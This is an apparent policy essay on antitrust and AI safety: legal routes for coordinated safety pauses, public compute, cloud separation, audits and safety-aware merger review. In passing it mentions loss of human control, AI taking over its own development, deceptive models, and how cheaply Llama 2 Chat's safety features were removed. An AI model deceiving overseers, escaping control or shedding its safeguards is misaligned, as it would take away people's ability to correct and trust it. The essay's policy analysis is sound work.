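The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reported that in February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should cover, with comments due by 24 April. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, asked for guidance on safety testing and standards. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information* proposed a safe harbour for AI safety work that would exclude bare agreements on prices or output. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that in April the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi,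 warned AI companies about unlawful information-sharing and collaboration. By early August the agencies had issued nothing on AI security.

Guidance also can't stop lawsuits by consumers or state governments. Even a friendly statement from both agencies would not have prevented the September case.

Companies can seek advance clearance by describing a specific plan to the Justice Department, which states in a letter whether it would be likely to challenge the plan. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department quickly issued several of these letters to medical suppliers that wanted to work together, according to ProMarket. Officials can examine the actual terms, which should appeal to critics worried about competition. But a normal review often takes months, and a favourable letter doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing or, strictly speaking, bind the department itself.

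A narrow exemption in law would give companies the firmest protection. Congress has already passed one for cybersecurity, 20 months after the agencies said in 2014 that antitrust should not block companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a similar bill for AI, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would cover six groups of risks, including help with biological weapons, loss of human control and theft by China, and would protect coordinated delays as well as shared information. According to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), senators had also secured a narrow AI exemption in the annual defence bill at one stage earlier in the year.

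Companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with one of these risks. They would also have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay, and the department could ask a court to stop it. These safeguards partly address the critics' objection, but they make the protection less certain. A judge might doubt that a pause was exclusively about safety if it saved each company $5 billion. The exemption could protect a profitable cartel if courts ignored such savings, but cautious lawyers might still advise against a pause if courts took them seriously. Critics can also object that companies would not have to wait for the department's approval before a delay.

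The last option is for a government body to bring the companies together. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bill that would do this for cyber defence. Officials could set the agenda and keep prices and launch plans out of the discussion. Their presence alone would not make an agreement legal, since the Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' tacit approval did not protect oil companies from liability for fixing prices.

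The Defense Production Act goes further, giving companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used this power for medical supplies in 2020. Miller argues more generally in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves developers more room to cooperate than talk of a waiver suggests.

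A convenor can still favour the companies it invites. The Frontier Model Forum has only six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and no start-up is among them. A government forum with the same members would give the largest developers early warnings and a say in standards, while their smaller competitors would have neither.

Karpf's question, whether AI companies should be allowed to police themselves, applies to all four remedies. A law that ordered developers to pause in defined circumstances would avoid that question and need no antitrust exemption. Amodei moved in this direction in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), they include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. In June Felstead had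 seen no sign that Congress would soon require pauses, but the Senate draft that emerged in September would let the government block unsafe models.

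## Where do the two sides agree, and which policies would serve both?

Competition critics and safety researchers both think that a few private companies have too much power over AI, and both want governments to act before harm occurs. They disagree about licensing, open-weight models, how many developers there should be, how far to trust the state and which harms deserve attention first.

### What both sides want

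The AI Now Institute argues that people should ask whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who study AI-assisted coups, worry about the same lack of accountability. They describe leaders keeping a developer's best systems to themselves. Korinek and Vipra connect the two concerns by arguing that if AI could do any mental work, the companies controlling it would gain power far beyond the market, and competition policy would become "a vital check against excessive power consolidation".

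Neither group thinks voluntary promises are enough. Leading AI companies made safety commitments to the Biden administration in 2023. A year later, according to the AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action*, the companies could list the tests they had run but could not show that these had reduced any risk. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without its usual safety documentation because it did not consider it a frontier model. Anderljung and colleagues also regarded self-regulation as only a beginning. In September 2026, Sarah Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, described AI as an unregulated sector in a "race to the bottom", much as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had in their model.

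Both groups want regulators to have the power to demand information and set rules in advance. Anderljung and colleagues want this because they think some harms are too large to rely on punishment afterwards, while Narechania and Sitaraman fear that regulators who wait will face a stronger industry.

Narechania and Sitaraman suggest using the bottlenecks in the supply chain against dangerous users. Governments could hold cloud companies liable for what their customers do, or require every cloud user to have a licence. This is close to compute governance, though both scholars want to weaken the companies at those bottlenecks. They acknowledge that such checks might make it harder for new companies to enter the market.

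People in both groups also support public computing capacity, but for different reasons. AI Now wants it to serve communities and stay independent of industry and the military. Some safety researchers would prioritise using it for defences against cyberattacks and pandemics.

### Where they disagree

The two sides' positions on open-weight models are partly compatible. Many safety researchers want to restrict the most dangerous releases. Narechania and Sitaraman don't call for a ban, but they expect so little from open models that they could accept limits on a few very dangerous ones without weakening their case for competition much.

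The disagreement over how many frontier developers there should be is harder to resolve. Critics generally want more of them, while some safety researchers fear a race and others fear a monopoly.

Critics call for regulation but also have reservations about the state. AI Now warns that a nation-state's interests can conflict with those of its people, especially people vulnerable to state violence. Safety researchers who study coups have a similar fear, though other safety researchers would give a government agency the power to stop a training run. Courts and independent regulators matter to both critics and safety researchers because of this concern about state power.

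The two sides disagree most about which harms to prioritize. AI Now thinks talk of existential risk distracts from wages, prices, surveillance and pollution, and considers artificial general intelligence a myth that helps the companies claiming to build it. AI has become much more capable since AI Now wrote this in 2025, which makes it harder to dismiss very powerful systems as a myth. But that progress doesn't reduce the present harms, and a government can address them and existential risk together.

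AI Now wants to halt large new data centres until there are rules to protect local residents and electricity customers, and two counties in the Atlanta area had temporarily paused new projects by May 2025. Some safety researchers would also welcome a national halt, because it would slow the growth of compute. But a halt would probably increase concentration, because Google and Microsoft would keep their existing data centres while newcomers could not build any.

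### Five policies and two questions

To serve both groups, a policy should lower the risk of catastrophe and also lower concentration, or at least the power that comes with it, but few proposals clearly do both.

| Policy | Lowers concentration? | Lowers catastrophic risk? | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public compute | Very slightly | Yes, if it supports safety research | Small American programmes; EU still choosing sites |
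| Separating clouds from model development | Somewhat | Unclear | No government has imposed it on AI |
| Equal treatment and easier switching between clouds | Somewhat | Little effect, if clouds can refuse dangerous customers | EU duties partly in place or planned |
| Disclosure and audits for the largest developers | Little direct effect | Probably, by a modest amount | Laws in three US states and the EU |
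| Merger review that considers safety | Yes, if safety can only count against a deal | Slightly | No specific AI safety test |

### Public compute

A government can own chips or buy computing time, then offer computing power to researchers and small companies. Narechania and Sitaraman call this a public option. It gives customers an alternative to private clouds, which then have a reason to keep prices down and quality up.

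In the United States, the idea led to the National AI Research Resource. AI Now traces it to a 2021 report in which a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned that consolidation of the AI industry threatened American competitiveness. A federal task force later estimated that the full programme would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The pilot that began in January 2024 was far smaller and relied partly on donations. Nvidia promised $24 million of computing, Amazon offered credits for at least 20 research projects, and OpenAI pledged $1 million of access to its models. By mid-2025 the pilot had helped more than 300 researchers. At the early 2024 rental price, Nvidia's donation would have paid for about an eighth of the 20,000-chip training run described earlier.

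Some states have their own plans for public compute. California's SB 53 provided for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cluster that would preferably belong to the University of California, and to report by January 2027. But the law made this work depend on funding in a later budget, so CalCompute is still only a plan. New York's Empire AI combines over $400 million in public and private money for seven research institutions, about twice the cost of that training run.

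The EU's plan for "AI gigafactories" is much larger. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), an announcement from the EU's supercomputing body, describes up to seven industry-led sites. The EU and national governments would commit to buying computing time as anchor customers, to reduce the risk for private investors. DW (2026) put the total at over €30 billion ($34 billion), including €10 billion of public money. Most of that public money would come from the EU budget that starts in 2028.

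The European Commission's *AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that an informal call drew 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries. EuroHPC JU closed one part of the competition on 3 December but extended the other to 4 February 2027 because some governments needed more time to find the money (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). The winners should begin operating within 18 months of their selection, so probably not before the second half of 2028.

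Private spending is far larger. The AI industry's capital spending is around $1 trillion a year, so the whole gigafactory budget equals about 12 days of it. The public share of that budget, roughly $11 billion over several years, is less than OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025.

The comparison looks similar when measured in chips. When the Commission first announced the gigafactories, it described sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip were as fast as Google's TPUv7, seven sites would have about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, slightly less than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The world total was about 20 million at that time. If it kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach about 350 million by the end of 2028, and the gigafactories would have less than 1% of it even if their chips were twice as fast as the TPUv7.

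AI Now's main objection is that public compute often sends public money back to the dominant companies. The service through which Nvidia made its donation ran partly on Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's data centres. Owning the hardware reduces dependence on those clouds, but the money then goes to chipmakers. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a cloud that universities, nonprofits and government own together. Its owners would have no reason to copy users' ideas or overcharge them, but they would still need chips from outside suppliers.

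Public compute can be useful without matching OpenAI's. It makes up less than 1% of the market, so it can't do much to bring down prices. But academics could use it to test companies' claims and study how models fail, which often takes far less compute than training a frontier model. Removing Llama 2 Chat's safety features, for example, cost very little.

Public compute can also work against safety. The gigafactories are meant to support frontier training, so they could add another competitor to the AI race. Governments should therefore apply the same safety rules to public clusters as to private ones, so that they don't fund a risk they are trying to control elsewhere.

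### Separating clouds from models

Structural separation forbids a company that controls an essential input from competing with the customers who need it. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred American railroads from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, so that they could not favour their own cargo. Narechania and Sitaraman would apply the same principle to clouds and the layers above them. AI Now would go further by requiring the large technology companies to spin off their cloud businesses and barring chip designers from investing in AI developers. For example, Google would have to separate Gemini from its cloud, and Nvidia could not own part of Anthropic.

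One argument for separation is that American antitrust law offers little help to a customer who must buy from a competitor. In 2009 the Supreme Court considered a complaint that AT&T charged rival internet providers high wholesale prices while selling its own service cheaply. It ruled that AT&T had no duty to deal with the rivals in the wholesale market, and so no duty to leave them room to compete. A cloud company that overcharged a rival developer might use a similar defence. Separation would remove the company's reason to overcharge. It is also fairly easy to enforce, since regulators only have to check whether the company is in the forbidden business.

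The idea has come closest to being used in the Justice Department's case against Google's search monopoly. AI Now notes that the department initially proposed restricting Google's investments in AI companies but later revised the proposal.

Separating DeepMind from Google could reduce the concentration of compute ownership, depending on who kept the chips. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and DeepMind was using roughly a third of that. If DeepMind became independent and took those chips with it, Google would hold about 17% and DeepMind about 8%. Their combined contribution to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index would fall from 625 points to about 350. If DeepMind rented the chips from Google instead, the index of compute ownership would not change, though Google would have less reason to treat other developers badly.

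The strongest objection to a strict separation between cloud companies and model developers is that it would end a major source of funding. Microsoft, Amazon and Google financed OpenAI and Anthropic when few others would have spent as much. One reply is that OpenAI and Anthropic are now large enough to attract other investors, but the next start-up may need a rich backer just as OpenAI did. Governments could ban cloud companies from making models but let them hold small non-voting stakes in companies that do. This would preserve some of the funding, but cloud companies would still have some incentive to favour the companies they had invested in.

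A ban that covered companies of every size could also hurt newcomers. SpaceX and Anthropic both train frontier models and have small shares of the cloud market. They would have to give up one of these businesses, which could help the three leading clouds. Applying the ban only to clouds with at least, say, 10% of the market would avoid this.

Separation could make AI safer or less safe. A cloud company with no models of its own would be better placed to check customers' training runs, because it could not use their plans to compete with them. But an independent DeepMind could no longer rely on Google's advertising profits, and might release models sooner to bring in revenue. The racing model can't settle the question because it doesn't include where a developer's money comes from.

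### Equal treatment and easier switching

A milder remedy lets a cloud company keep its own models but requires it to treat competing developers equally. American regulators long required railroads and telephone companies to publish their prices and charge similar customers the same. AI Now would also forbid cloud companies from using customers' data to compete with them and from punishing customers who develop rival products.

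Switching rules make it easier for customers to leave a cloud provider. Telephone customers had to give up their numbers when they changed companies until regulators made the numbers portable. Common technical standards could similarly make it easier to move work from one company's cloud to another. In the EU, the expected gatekeeper duties for Amazon and Microsoft and the Data Act's ban on switching fees would remove some of the barriers to switching.

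Narechania and Sitaraman consider equal-treatment rules second best because such rules are harder to enforce than separation. A regulator has to compare prices, delivery dates and technical support across many customers, who may be afraid to complain about a company they depend on. The two remedies can work together, though, because a cloud company without its own models could still overcharge some customers or refuse to serve them.

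Scarcity makes equal treatment harder to define. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips available, OpenAI asks for 150,000, and 20 start-ups ask for 2,500 each. One rule that seems fair is to give everyone half of what they requested, which would be 75,000 chips for OpenAI and 1,250 for each start-up. Next time, all of them will ask for more than they need. Reserving some capacity for small customers would do more for competition, but it would openly favour them instead of treating everyone the same.

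A duty to serve everyone could force a cloud company to accept a customer who seems to be training a dangerous model. The law would need an exception for safety, and a cloud company with its own models might use it to turn away a competitor. Making it easier to switch cloud companies would also help a customer who fails one company's checks move to another.

Some sharing rules would make the race closer. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest requiring competitors to use federated learning, in which several companies improve a shared model while each keeps its own data. This would reduce the advantage of a company with a lot of private data. But in the racing model, a leader with a close rival has to cut its precautions, so reducing the leader's advantage could make the outcome more dangerous.

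### Who should check the customers?

Breaking up the largest cloud providers would give regulators more companies to watch. Fifteen providers instead of five would still be manageable, but a small one might be more tempted to accept a suspicious customer for the revenue. Developers could also hide a large training run more easily by dividing it among providers. If they had to report any run above 10²⁶ operations, a developer could split a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ equally among four providers, and each would see only 3 × 10²⁵.

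A neutral public body could solve much of this problem. Every cloud provider would report customers whose use passed a threshold set well below the limit, and the body would add up each developer's use across providers. American tax law already works this way for cash, requiring businesses to report payments of more than $10,000, including related payments that together exceed that amount. The body would also decide whether a customer had met the safety conditions, and providers would only grant or cut off access. A customer that failed could not switch to another provider, and Microsoft could not use safety as an excuse to refuse a competitor.

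Having cloud providers report on their customers to a shared body would make competition and oversight more compatible. Regulators would no longer need the market to have only a few providers, and providers would need to know less about their customers' plans. Training spread across dozens of small private clusters could still escape oversight, since the body would only see customers of the clouds that reported to it.

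The body's own power would be an obvious danger. Its records would show where every frontier developer trained its models, and a president who controlled it could cut off a political opponent's compute. It would need court review and strict limits on what it could collect. AI Now would probably object if the body belonged to a security agency, and so should safety researchers who fear a coup. No such body exists today. The American export rule of November 2026 leaves the checking to chip sellers and data centres.

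### Disclosure and audits for the largest developers

Disclosure gives regulators facts they would otherwise have to take on trust, and outside auditors can check whether a developer follows its own safety rules. The three American state laws already use a revenue test to put most of these duties on the largest developers.

AI Now wants every developer of a general-purpose model, not only the largest companies, to publish detailed information about its training data, and it opposes broad exemptions anywhere in the supply chain. Some safety researchers also have reason to dislike the revenue test, because a small company can make a dangerous model. But costly audits for everyone would hurt the small competitors that critics want to encourage. A sensible compromise is to require a short report from every developer of a powerful model but audit only the largest developers, which is roughly how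 the Illinois law works.

If an AI developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, and there are few agreed standards to hold it to. Congress addressed a similar problem in financial auditing in 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, by creating a public board to inspect auditors and set standards for them. A similar board for AI could also assign auditors to developers. Regulators would need technical staff too. According to AI Now, only two American enforcement agencies were known in January 2025 to be able to investigate AI systems properly, and both had since lost many of their technical staff.

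These measures do little to reduce concentration by themselves, but lawmakers could make them more useful to competition authorities at almost no cost. A yearly filing could list each developer's compute suppliers, exclusive contracts and investor rights. With such a filing, officials might have noticed Microsoft's growing influence over OpenAI while the CMA could still review it.

### Merger review that considers safety

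Under merger law, authorities normally consider only whether a deal would harm competition. AI Now wants them to examine more deals in advance, including the hiring of whole teams and unusual credit arrangements, but on competition grounds. A safety test would require them to consider also whether a deal would make a catastrophe more likely. For example, a buyer might plan to close a start-up's safety team, or to acquire the only independent company able to test the buyer's own models.

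Merger law has some precedent for considering goals other than competition. British ministers can intervene in certain mergers to protect financial stability or the variety of news media. American courts have been stricter. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled that wider social or economic benefits could not justify an anticompetitive merger between two Philadelphia banks.

Safety can be an argument for a merger as well as against one. Suppose five equal frontier developers compete and two of them merge to slow the race. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index rises from 2,000 to 2,800, eight times the increase at which American agencies presume harm. In the simplest version of the racing model, with enmity at its highest, going from five teams to four lowers the risk only from 80% to 75%. Even in a model that favours mergers, therefore, the merger brings a small safety benefit and a large increase in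 concentration, and the merging companies would have a strong incentive to exaggerate the benefit.

Under a one-way rule, authorities could block a deal or impose conditions on it for safety reasons, but could not approve an anticompetitive deal because the companies promised to be more careful. They might require the buyer to keep the smaller company's safety commitments, or to keep giving outside researchers access to its models. Competition officials know little about biological weapons or deceptive models, so a specialist agency would have to advise them. Some safety researchers would still object that the rule could prevent a merger that would have slowed a dangerous race. They could ask lawmakers to slow every developer instead, which would leave the number of competitors unchanged.
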